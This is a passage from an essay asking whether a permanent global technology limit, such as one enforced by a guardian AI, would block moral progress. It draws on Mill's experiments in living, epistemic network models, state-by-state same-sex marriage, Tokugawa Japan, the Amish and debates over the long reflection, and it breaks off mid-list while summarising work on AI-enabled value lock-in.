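A narrow limit aimed at preventing catastrophe would have allowed the pill, the washing machine, infant formula and antibiotics, because none of them could plausibly have destroyed a civilization. It would not have allowed the pill if the people who wrote it could also have banned whatever they thought corrupting. The Comstock Act classed contraceptives with obscene books, and its supporters considered both a serious danger to society. So how much a narrow limit protects moral change depends on whether it covers only physical dangers.

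A broad limit imposed in 1900 would have stopped most of these inventions, and its enforcers could not have known what they were giving up. A few people expected large effects. Thomas Edison predicted in 1912 that electricity would free much of women's energy for wider uses than housework. Bailey's study of the pill opens with H. G. Wells's 1931 forecast that, a century later, Sanger's birth control movement would be the most influential of all time. Both men were right to expect change, but neither could have told an enforcer which inventions would matter, how much, or how. Even economists with complete records of the pill's first sixty years still disagree about whether it delayed marriage at all.

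## Social experiments under one set of global rules

Many changes in how people live need no new technology. For example, a village can hold its land in common, and a town can choose its officials by lot. A permanent limit on technology might therefore leave a lot of room for moral progress, as long as people can still try such changes and learn from the results.

### Why thinking may not be enough

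John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people find out how to live partly by trying different ways of living. Lee (2003), in *Experiments in Living*, quotes his view that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically", as long as the trial does not injure others. Later philosophers took the term "experiment in living" from this passage, and use it to mean a way of life that people try and whose results are evidence about how to live.

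Elizabeth Anderson, whose work on abolition stresses practical trials, wrote an influential paper in 1991 on Mill's idea of experiments in living. The philosopher Eric Schliesser explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) that her main example is Mill's own life. Mill's father had brought him up on Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At 20, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if every reform he worked for succeeded, and he sank into a long depression. Poetry helped him recover, and he came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. On Anderson's reading, Mill had tested Bentham's theory by living according to it and found that it failed.

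Mill could hardly have got this evidence from argument alone, since he had known the arguments since childhood. But it comes from one man's own experience, as Schliesser points out, and overwork might also explain the depression.

Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, applies Mill's idea to politics. Many philosophers think political rules are justified when citizens share reasons for accepting them. Muldoon thinks a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else. A permanent limit fails this test for the technology it bans, but a narrow one would leave people free to reject the consensus on most other subjects.

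In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a society has to leave room for discoveries it cannot predict, because nobody knows everything that affects whether people achieve their aims. If anyone did, he thought, there would be little reason to leave people free. A freedom that one person in a million uses may benefit the rest more than a freedom that everyone uses. An enforcer therefore could not find out which freedoms to protect by asking people which ones they want.

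Hayek objected more to officials who decide case by case than to general laws that people know in advance. By that standard, a published ban on laser enrichment would do less damage than Goertzel's Nanny, which would decide for itself what to forbid. But Hayek's argument supports experiments only where people can survive a failure, as does Fudenberg and Levine's comparison of policies.

The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument to the distant future in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wants a "morally exploratory world", which keeps its options open so that better moral views can win people over. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists developments that MacAskill thinks could end this exploration, including a world government and a dominant AI that carries out fixed rules, and a guardian AI would resemble both.

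MacAskill's critics think he says too little about how the exploration would work. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), Schliesser complains that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is the Chinese cities where Deng Xiaoping tried different economic rules. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) dismisses his proposal for more "charter cities" like these as quixotic. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser adds that a world devoted to open-minded exploration must also tolerate closed-minded and morally cautious communities. They may be useful to everyone else because they preserve practices the majority has dropped.

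### What counts as a result

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that people who have experienced two pleasures are best placed to compare them. The same test seems reasonable for two ways of living, but it is hard to apply. People who join an unusual community are rarely typical, and members may get used to a bad life because they know no other. The judges should therefore include people who left and people who grew up there, as well as those who stayed.

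Even people who know a failed social experiment well can disagree about what it proves. In 1825 the Welsh manufacturer Robert Owen founded New Harmony, a community in Indiana that was meant to share its property. It broke up within about two years. One of Owen's sons blamed the odd mixture of people who had joined, while Josiah Warren, a former member, blamed common ownership. Warren then opened a shop in Cincinnati where customers paid partly in hours of their own labour.

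The results of a social experiment are easier to interpret when many communities repeat it. In most of the early kibbutzim, the collective settlements of Israel, children slept in communal houses away from their parents. Many who had grown up this way wanted their own children at home, and by the late 1990s almost every kibbutz had given up the practice. This is fairly strong evidence against the practice because many communities had tried it for decades, and residents could compare their lives with those of families in nearby towns.

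Outsiders are better placed to judge whether an experiment harms other people. *When experiments in living go awry* argues that Mill's principles allow outsiders to condemn a way of life very harshly, but to stop it by force only if it harms others. A guardian AI that followed Mill would therefore need to distinguish between a community that its neighbours dislike and one that endangers them.

### When everyone sees the same early results

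A second reason to want many experiments at once is that early results can mislead. The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined this danger in computer models published in 2007 and 2010, which extend the bandit problem to a group of learners. Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe the simpler version. Everyone knows that option A succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Option B really succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time, but the learners think its rate could be either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round:

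1. Each learner tries whichever option they think better 1,000 times.
2. They look at their own results and those of the learners they are in touch with.
3. They use all these results to update their belief about B by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If every learner comes to prefer A, nobody tries B again and the group never discovers its mistake.

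This can easily happen, because B will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46 per cent of batches. Suppose a learner who is 52 per cent sure that B is better sees a batch with 485 successes. By Bayes' rule, her confidence falls to 49 per cent, so she switches to A. If the whole group sees only that batch, everyone whose confidence was below 53 per cent also switches. If the learners instead form a circle in which each sees only two neighbours' results, some of them will probably keep trying B, and the others may switch back after seeing later results. Zollman concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

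Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most researchers focused on stomach acid as the cause. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Zollman suggested that doctors might have learned this sooner if fewer had trusted the 1954 study, although other philosophers doubt that the study had that much influence.

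Rosenstock and colleagues ran Zollman's model with many other settings and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially hard. With six learners and 1,000 tries a round, the circle did only about 2 percentage points better than the fully connected group when B's success rate was 51 per cent, and no better when it was 53 per cent. Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 learners and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12 per cent of the time, after 20 rounds on average. The circle always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds.

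They therefore advise against isolating people from each other's results. Gathering more data works better, as does having some people test the option they think is worse. Temporary disagreement itself, however, is beneficial across different models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reaches a similar conclusion about teams.

Social experiments look like one of the hard cases, because there are only about 200 countries, a new way of raising children takes a generation to test, and two decent arrangements may differ only slightly. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that real communities can seldom tell which case they are in, and that the models are too simple to closely match real communities. A single worldwide rule requiring one option is a more serious problem than any pattern of communication in these models, because even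 people who still believed in the other option could not try it.

### Same-sex marriage in the American states

The United States tested same-sex marriage one state at a time. Massachusetts legalised it first, in 2004. Another 34 states and Washington, D.C., followed before the Supreme Court extended it nationwide in June 2015, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*

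Some opponents of same-sex marriage had predicted that legalising it would lead fewer opposite-sex couples to marry. Dinno and Whitney (2013), in *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage*, tested this using marriage rates in every US state from 1989 to 2009 and found no significant effect in the short or long run. Only a few states had legalised same-sex marriage by 2009, most of them very recently, so the study could have missed a small effect. It still provided evidence against a moral objection, which nobody could have collected before some state had tried the change.

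Legalisation may also have changed attitudes towards gay people. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) used about a million responses collected over 12 years from people whose location they knew. Explicit bias is what people report about their own feelings, while researchers infer implicit bias from how quickly people pair words and pictures in a sorting task. Both were already falling before legalisation and fell faster afterwards, at "roughly double the rate" according to Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia*. But bias rose after the federal ruling in states that had not already legalised same-sex marriage.

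The dates differ from state to state, so a single national event cannot easily explain the pattern. But states did not choose their dates at random. A rapid change in attitudes that was already about to happen in a state could have caused both the new law and the later fall in bias. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, told McGill University (2019) that the effect might run in both directions. The million respondents had also chosen to visit a website about bias, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

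Hehman suggests that bias rose in the remaining states because support there had not yet reached a tipping point. If so, a worldwide authority that imposed a moral reform everywhere at once could increase bias in places where support was still low. However, the 35 early states must include some, such as Utah and Oklahoma, where federal courts had already forced the change, so the comparison does not cleanly separate states that chose legalisation from those that had it imposed. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* reports that scholars disagree over whether marriage laws change attitudes or merely reflect them, although most of the research links legalisation with greater public support for gay people's rights.

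Same-sex marriage seems to have needed very little new technology. When Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis in 1970, a clerk could have issued it using the technology of the time. Television and the internet probably helped later campaigners, and fertility treatment helped some couples to have children, but the reform did not depend on them. It depended on separate governments being able to make different marriage laws, and a guardian AI that controlled only dangerous technology would not take that power away.

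### Which experiments would stay open

Under a narrow limit, people could keep trying new family forms, property rules, religions and kinds of local government. None of these requires a dangerous machine, and people can abandon most of them if they go badly. But the method of enforcement could prevent some experiments. A religious community that refused to have cameras in its homes could live under a limit on uranium or chips, but not under Bostrom's universal surveillance.

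Some other experiments would be hard to permit because they might give people the means to escape the limit. One is human enhancement, at least if it produced people far more intelligent than the designers of the enforcement. Goertzel's Nanny might treat such enhancement as a threat to its work. Mill's principle gives a separate reason for caution about changes that children inherit, since the children did not agree to the experiment and could never leave it.

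Digital minds would be computer programs that think and perhaps feel, and some might be copies of human brains. They could copy themselves, and they would run on the same kinds of chips as the AI systems the limits are meant to stop. If a guardian AI banned digital minds, people would never learn how to live alongside them or what they would come to value.

A distant settlement would be hard to allow because the enforcer could not see what its people were building. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a question and its answer would take more than eight. The enforcer would have to send a copy of itself or forbid the journey, and either way, people could not try living without its rules. Delaying settlement might have some value, though, because MacAskill worries, according to Reason, that the first settlers' laws could determine who gets to use other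 worlds for a very long time.

### Variety, selection and a peaceful world

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humanity is already losing the variety it needs to correct its mistakes, even without a guardian AI. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures have improved mainly by natural selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures. War, famine or disease often destroyed those that adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours took their place. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, he says, into one worldwide elite culture. Cultures now rarely die out, and activists change their norms quickly for reasons unrelated to survival.

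Hanson expects such a culture to drift into customs that undermine it, and gives falling birth rates as the clearest sign. He thinks the problem lies in norms that no individual can easily change alone, not in business or technology, where companies can still vary their methods and fail one at a time. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains why this should worry people who care little about survival for its own sake, because a culture in decline would become worse at achieving whatever it values.

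Hanson's description of a single world culture is open to doubt. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance. Hanson could answer that elites have converged even if the wider public has not. A larger problem is that selection favours whatever customs help a culture survive and spread, and conquest and slavery have often done so. A culture can also correct a mistake without dying, as the kibbutzim did when they brought their children home.

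If Hanson is right, a guardian AI that kept the peace everywhere would further weaken selection, and uniform rules would also reduce variety. He accepts that the remedies are unattractive. Splitting the world into small, closed groups would slow innovation and be hard to enforce, while more war and poverty would do obvious harm.

A guardian AI could, however, preserve variety by protecting small communities from stronger neighbours. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had followed a law against killing for centuries when Māori invaders killed many of them and enslaved the rest in 1835. The conquest showed that the Moriori could not defend themselves against an armed enemy, but it was not evidence that their way of life was bad, and with a reliable protector they could have continued it.

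MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, in which people may have to fix some rules permanently to stop one set of values from taking over completely. He suggests, for example, international norms to keep any single country from becoming too populous. Schliesser agrees that lasting diversity depends on institutions that prevent empire, but in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* he argues that MacAskill neglects them.

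In reply to MacAskill, Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to limit competition between cultures is itself the most likely way for one set of values to become permanent. This objection is strongest against a guardian that decides which communities deserve protection, and weaker against one that stops invasions and guarantees each person's right to leave. Even that guarantee requires judgements, such as how much a child must learn about the outside world to have a real choice about leaving.

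Protection could also keep bad experiments going for too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that methods for keeping scientists' approaches diverse can do harm if they delay agreement on a theory that works. The right to leave would reduce this problem, because a community that treated its members badly would tend to lose them. But leaving would help only if members had somewhere different to go, and a worldwide rule would still apply wherever they went.

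## Tokugawa Japan and the Amish as societies that limited technology

Tokugawa Japan and the Amish each limited many technologies at once and kept the limits for generations. The Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers, held power in Japan from 1603 to 1868. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have spent more than a century deciding which modern devices their members may own. Japan's rulers feared rebellion and foreign religion, and the Amish feared that their communities would break up. Neither was trying to prevent a global catastrophe, but people have lived whole lives under both sets of rules, which nobody has yet done under a ban on advanced AI.

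### What Japan restricted

In the 1630s the shogunate, the shogun's government, forbade Japanese people to go abroad and made returning punishable by death. It also expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries had made many converts. After that the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade, and from 1641 they had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki. In 1635 the shogunate limited the size of ships, but it soon exempted merchant vessels.

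From 1630, inspectors in Nagasaki kept out books that Jesuits had written in Chinese. Like the Catholic censors in Italy, they judged books partly by their authors, so they stopped a translation of Euclid's geometry along with the religious works. In 1721 the shogunate told people not to devise new kinds of clothing, tools or sweets, but craftsmen kept inventing. In 1851 Tanaka Hisashige finished a clock that could run for a year on one winding.

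### Whether Japan gave up the gun

The best-known story about Tokugawa Japan comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. He claimed that the Japanese, who had used guns heavily in the wars of the sixteenth century, almost completely abandoned them for more than 200 years. The story appealed to people who hoped countries might give up nuclear weapons in the same way.

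Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains why Japanese historians reject the claim that Tokugawa Japan gave up guns. Villagers legally kept guns to hunt and to drive wild animals off their crops. In Matsumoto, a domain ruled by a local lord, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. An order of 1588 told farmers to hand in their guns and other weapons, but in practice officials cared mostly about swords, because wearing one marked a man as a warrior.

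The government controlled the use of guns against people fairly well. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and protesting farmers also informally understood that neither side would shoot at the other. Villages handled much of the daily control of guns, and one took away a man's gun because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

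Tokugawa Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. Gunsmiths needed official approval for their sales, and after a rebellion ended in 1638 there were no serious wars for two centuries. The flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, was known in Japan by 1643 but never spread. When American warships arrived in 1853, the domains hurried to improve their firearms, according to the Nippon Foundation. Peace and regulation both held development back, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Tokugawa Japan is therefore a better precedent for freezing a weapon's development than for abolishing the weapon, at least while no rival is near enough to exploit the freeze.

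### What Japanese scholars and doctors still achieved

Mathematicians did well, building on Chinese textbooks and needing little equipment. In 1683 Seki Takakazu worked out determinants, a tool for solving systems of equations, ten years before Leibniz described them in a letter. His pupil Takebe Katahiro calculated π to about 40 decimal places in 1722. Amateurs hung wooden tablets with geometry problems in temples and shrines. But few of these mathematicians applied their methods to motion or forces, as Newton had, so their work contributed little to physics.

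Medicine drew more on foreign books. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune, who wanted a better calendar, let in foreign works that did not promote Christianity. A few scholars then learned Dutch to study European science. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed woman. Unlike the Chinese charts they had learned from, the book's pictures matched her body. They and several colleagues published a translation in 1774, although most of them had known hardly any Dutch when they started.

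In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour from a 60-year-old woman after putting her to sleep with a drink made from thorn apple, monkshood and other plants. Surgeons in Boston first publicly demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic 42 years later. Hanaoka had combined Chinese herbal medicine with European surgery and spent about twenty years testing the drink. He made his students keep the recipe secret, and doctors abroad did not hear of it for decades.

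Isolation helped delay the smallpox vaccine's arrival in Japan. Edward Jenner published his discovery in 1798, and the vaccine reached Macau, on the Chinese coast, in 1805. Japanese doctors read about it, but no live vaccine survived the journey to Nagasaki until 1849. The restrictions were not the only cause, because vaccine spoiled easily on long voyages, but more ships would have meant more attempts. Once the vaccine arrived, doctors spread it through much of the country within months.

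### Slow growth

*Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates how far Japanese incomes fell behind British incomes, in international dollars at 1990 prices.

| Year | Japan's population (millions) | Income per person, Japan | Income per person, Britain | Japan as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 17.0 | $667 | $1,077 | 62% |
| 1721 | 31.3 | $675 | $1,605 | 42% |
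| 1804 | 30.7 | $828 | $2,080 | 40% |
| 1846 | 32.2 | $903 | $2,997 | 30% |
| 1874 | 34.5 | $1,011 | $4,191 | 24% |

Before 1721 the economy grew only about as fast as the population, which nearly doubled. Income per person then rose by about a third by 1846, helped by rural industry. These figures are rough because Bassino and colleagues infer the output of industry and services from town size and population density, using a relationship they measured in later data. They put the margin of error at about 10 per cent. But even if the 1721 figure is 10 per cent too low and the 1846 figure 10 per cent too high, income per person still rose by about 9 per cent.

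Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) quotes Perrin's further claim that Japan had proved that a no-growth economy is compatible with prosperity and civilised life. The reviewer could not see how Japan proved this, and the later estimates suggest that its economy did grow.

Growth was still slow, at about 0.2 per cent a year between 1721 and 1846. It rose to 0.4 per cent between 1846 and 1874, and Bassino and colleagues think the reopening of ports to Western trade in the 1850s was probably one reason, but the same period includes the fall of the shogunate and the reforms that followed. Contact with Europe did not guarantee growth, since India traded with Europeans throughout these centuries and its income per person fell, though it was under British rule for part of that time.

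### Moral change in a closed country

In parts of eastern Japan in the eighteenth century, many parents killed newborns they did not intend to raise. The historian Fabian Drixler explains in *Mabiki* (2013) that they often saw themselves as responsible parents to the children they kept. Domain governments, worried about empty villages and lost taxes, campaigned against the practice. They distributed pictures that showed child-killing mothers as demons, paid allowances to families and kept records of pregnancies. During the nineteenth century, more and more parents raised all their children.

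This was moral progress by any standard that gives newborns the same moral standing as other people, although the officials' motives were mixed and the pregnancy records were intrusive. The campaigners needed woodblock prints, money and village registers, all of which had long existed in Japan.

Schooling spread too, mostly through small private schools. The sociologist Ronald Dore estimated that by 1868 just over 40 per cent of boys and about 10 per cent of girls got some formal education. More people could therefore read arguments for reform, though publishing them was risky.

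Hereditary status changed much less. Law and custom separated warriors from commoners and placed outcast groups below both. In the 1750s the physician Andō Shōeki wrote that rulers and warriors lived off farmers' work, and he imagined a society without ranks. Most of his writing stayed in manuscript until a scholar found it in 1899. The government abolished the legal category of outcast in 1871, three years after the Tokugawa fell, when Japan's new leaders were borrowing heavily from Western institutions. No one can say when the old system would have ended without that influence.

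### How Japan's limits ended

Yoshimune chose to relax the book rules, but in 1839 the shogunate punished the scholars Watanabe Kazan and Takano Chōei after they criticised its isolationist policy of firing on foreign ships. It softened that policy in 1842, after news came through Nagasaki that Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate lifted its limit on the size of ships within months and signed a treaty in 1854. Japanese scholars had for years offered reasons to reconsider, but the shogunate changed its policy because of a foreign threat.

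### How the Amish decide

Until about a century ago, many rural Amish used much the same technology as their neighbours, according to Peaceful Societies, a university website. They began to examine inventions more carefully when cars, electricity and home appliances spread.

Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes how the Amish limit technology. In 2015 more than 300,000 Amish lived in nearly 2,200 church districts, each with roughly 16 to 20 households. Twice a year, before communion, each district's members review the Ordnung, their mostly unwritten code of conduct. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, but only men can be ministers, and a bishop can delay a change by keeping it off the agenda.

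The sociologist Donald Kraybill told WKNO FM (2013) that Amish people usually try a device before their district rules on it. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* adds that leaders may permit something temporarily, or wait to see how it affects another district. The Amish therefore seldom have to judge a technology that nobody nearby has tried.

The Amish judge a device by what it would do to the community. Few think a car is wrong in itself, but they expect that owning one would scatter families, while a horse keeps people close to home. Elizabethtown College, which has a research centre on the Amish, reports that most groups reject electricity from public lines and that some use batteries for calculators, cash registers and copy machines. Many Amish may not own a car but will ride in a hired one. Nolt thinks this is consistent, because a person who has to ask for a ride stays dependent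 on others.

Amish rules on technology can change often, as they have for the telephone. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones by the early 1900s, but they collectively gave them up in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families later put shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, and business owners moved phones closer to their workshops. In the early 1990s, builders began to carry cell phones. Many districts might have accepted cell phones if they had not later included cameras and then internet access.

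By 2015 some Amish districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had reached a compromise in which members gave up their cell phones for a box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to a wireless network but does not provide texting or internet access. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar device that one builder's crew could carry in a plywood case and power from a car's cigarette lighter.

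Other Amish groups set different limits. Some of the strictest, in upstate New York, will not speak into a phone, so they ask neighbours to make calls for them. Kraybill counts about 40 Amish affiliations. They often disagree about the same device, and each can see the results of the others' experiments in living.

### What the Amish take from their neighbours

The Amish limit which technologies they own, but they depend on a surrounding society without those limits. WILL's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* describes a Lancaster workshop that had a propane forklift, hydraulic saws, cordless drills and a refrigerated milk tank. Outsiders designed the motors and batteries. The Amish also use modern hospitals but train almost no doctors or chemists of their own, because Amish children normally leave school at about 14.

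The Amish have contributed to medicine mostly by taking part in research run by outsiders. In 2008 geneticists reported that about 5 per cent of the Lancaster Amish they studied carried a mutation that lowers certain fats in the blood. Companies have since developed drugs that act on the same gene.

Young Amish adults decide whether to be baptised into the church, and in many settlements 85 per cent or more join. This suggests that many find the life worthwhile, but the choice is not entirely free, because those who leave have little schooling and, if already baptised, may be shunned by family and friends. In 1972, when the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school early, Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had not heard from all the children involved.

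### How unusual these cases are

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. For instance, governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas thinks the true number of delayed or abandoned technologies is higher, because abandoned projects leave few traces.

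He also lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. Nearly all the other examples he lists are single technologies that people abandoned because of cost, politics, risk or neglect. Such restraint seems fairly common, but societies that limit many technologies for generations are rare. With so few cases, Japan and the Amish can only suggest what might happen under a permanent limit, not what usually happens.

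### Without an outside world

Both societies relied on people who did not live under their rules. Without trade through Nagasaki, Japan would still have had its mathematics, but not the Dutch anatomy book or the smallpox vaccine. The Amish can watch a technology change their neighbours' lives, buy the parts of it they want, and leave if they disagree. They can also correct mistakes, since a district could disconnect telephones it had wrongly allowed or get a medicine it had wrongly refused from the nearest hospital.

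Under a worldwide limit, nobody could do any of this for the banned technology. By 1846 income per person in Japan had fallen to 30 per cent of the British level, and Japanese readers of foreign books could learn that Britain was pulling ahead. A restricted world might fall just as far behind what it could have been, but its people would have no unrestricted country to compare it with.

Outside pressure also made these limits harder to keep. Perry's warships forced Japan to change its policy before its own people had agreed on a new one. Amish businesses have to compete with firms that don't limit their technology, and Peaceful Societies (2017) describes an Amish meat seller in Philadelphia who accepts cell phones as part of staying in business. A guardian AI that enforced a limit everywhere would remove such pressure, so people could reconsider the rule without fearing that a rival would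 exploit their caution. Removing that pressure would also let a bad rule last longer.

If the limit were narrow, communities could still take different views of phones, cars and schools and learn from each other, as Amish districts do. A broad limit would leave them able to compare only different uses of technology that already existed.

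## Whether reflection and AI-run research could replace lost experience

Under a worldwide limit, people could not learn about the banned technology from neighbours who used it, the way the Amish do. They might make up for this by using the time that the limit's safety gave them to think much harder about what they value, and by having AI systems do the research that is too dangerous for people.

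### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. They then enter the long reflection, in which they work out what kind of future would be best. Only in the third stage do they set about achieving it. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes Ord's guess that the reflection would be worth "centuries (or more)". Ord hopes it would produce a true answer, or at least one that people would converge on under ideal conditions. If neither exists, he would accept the best compromise between the remaining views.

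William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, argues that because Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, people today are probably making errors just as serious. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The Earth may stay habitable for up to a billion years, and 10,000 years is 0.001 per cent of that. If value were spread evenly over that period, making the rest of the future 0.001 per cent better would make up for the value lost to the delay. But this calculation leaves out the about 400 generations who would live and die during the delay without whatever had been postponed.

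How much experience people would lose depends on how much they postponed. Ord said in 2026 that he would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy. These could go ahead once people had established that the risk was low or unavoidable. In the meantime, people would build narrower and safer tools, such as software that proves theorems. This makes the long reflection a fairly narrow limit, although *The Precipice* also lists genetic improvement of human biology among the steps to take only after careful thought.

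In his early descriptions of the long reflection, MacAskill assumed "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", which a world without superintelligence might never have. Ord believes he and MacAskill both meant the reflection to come before superintelligence. In that case, people would have to do most of it with ordinary human minds and modest AI.

Ord expects moral improvement to continue through the same messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion as before. He does not want a committee of philosophers to run the reflection, and fears that a formal structure could trap people in a mistake. He is optimistic because people made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, when very few of them were free to think about moral questions. But during those years people also invented new tools, traded, fought and lived under thousands of different governments.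 Nobody knows how much of the progress came from reflection, so the record is weak evidence that reflection alone could continue it.

### Flaws that more thinking may not fix

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that lack of time to think isn't humanity's main problem. More serious, in his view, is that every major moral theory has deep problems and that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising it. He adds that they treat morality partly as a contest for status, and that flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He concludes that humans are not ready to build or oversee very powerful AI. His main hope is that humans, who have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on such flaws over a very long time, may continue to do so if nobody gains the power to derail that progress.

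Ord replied that he agrees with most of this and sees it as part of the same project, but he would make the world safe first and reflect afterwards. Dai thinks people can't secure the world until they have largely corrected themselves, because they might otherwise lead the process to a bad end or stop early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, a guardian AI presents a problem because it would have to come at the beginning, when the people writing its goals would still have all the flaws on his list.

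Readers of Dai's essay asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and one suspected the answer was "never". Another objected that people have "ethical data" only about what they have experienced. For example, a student may be certain she wants to be a doctor, train for ten years and discover in her first month on the job that she hates it. More thinking at 17 might not have warned her, but a few weeks in a hospital could have. People could likewise reflect for a thousand years on a technology nobody had used and still be wrong about what living with it would be like. The reader who objected recommended moving forward in small steps and seeing what happens, but a complete ban prevents this for the technology it covers.

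### Whether the reflection would freeze the world

Robin Hanson, the economist who worries about cultural drift, considers the long reflection a very bad idea. He points out that many small choices, each easy to reverse, can add up within a few decades to a change that is extremely hard to undo, as happened with the spread of the car. To prevent every such change for centuries, an authority would have to control far more than a few dangerous laboratories, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. Meanwhile, people would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

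Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed to stop all new technology and choices. Hanson's point about world government is much weaker against a narrow limit. Cities, languages and families would keep changing, often irreversibly, without anyone having to control them. But somebody would still have to decide which changes counted as radical. Treatments for the diseases of old age might gradually add decades to people's lives, and it would be hard to say which treatment had gone beyond ordinary medicine and changed human nature.

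A narrow limit does less to address Hanson's worry that the regime might never end, because whether it ends depends on how people make that decision. The MIRI draft, for instance, would let any member of its governing council block an amendment. People could also become attached to an old ban even as everything else in their lives changed, since few would miss a technology their families had done without for two hundred years.

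Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that to reach safety, people would first have to make the kind of decision the reflection is supposed to examine. To end the risk of nuclear war, for example, they might need a global government, or a single power that controlled all the weapons. A guardian AI is an even clearer case, because its designers would have to choose its goals before the reflection began. A treaty that humans enforce would commit people to less, since they could repeal it.

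Stocker also expects people to break the agreement. Whoever reached the galaxy first might gain more than they lost by cutting the reflection short, and the more people expected others to break the agreement, the less reason they would have to wait. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could make everyone comply. A narrow limit would give most people less reason to cheat, but it might cover the technologies that states most wanted.

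Stocker's other main doubt is whether philosophers would do better work in a vacuum. He points out that the Greek historian Thucydides meant his account of the Peloponnesian War to last for all time, but could write it only because he lived through particular events. He adds that philosophers would not be in a vacuum anyway, because they might defend the society they lived in, as Aristotle defended slavery.

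Under a narrow limit, philosophers would still have plenty of new events and ways of living to learn from. But they could be biased in favour of the limit, especially if they believed they owed their lives to it.

Finally, Stocker suspects that there is no single answer to find, because good values can conflict. No city could have fully combined the broad political participation Athens offered its citizens with the discipline of Sparta. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted a complete plan for the universe, but revising a limit doesn't require one. People who disagree about the best society might still agree that a particular ban now does more harm than good.

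### What AI could preserve

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine how AI could make a set of values or an institution last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They also expect that people could learn to align such systems, given enough time and effort. They argue that extreme stability would be feasible but leave open how likely it is.

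An institution that wanted to last could proceed in four steps:

1. It stores its values in a mind as well as a text. Nobody can ask the authors of an old constitution about a new invention, but people could put the question to a stored AI or a digital copy of a human brain.
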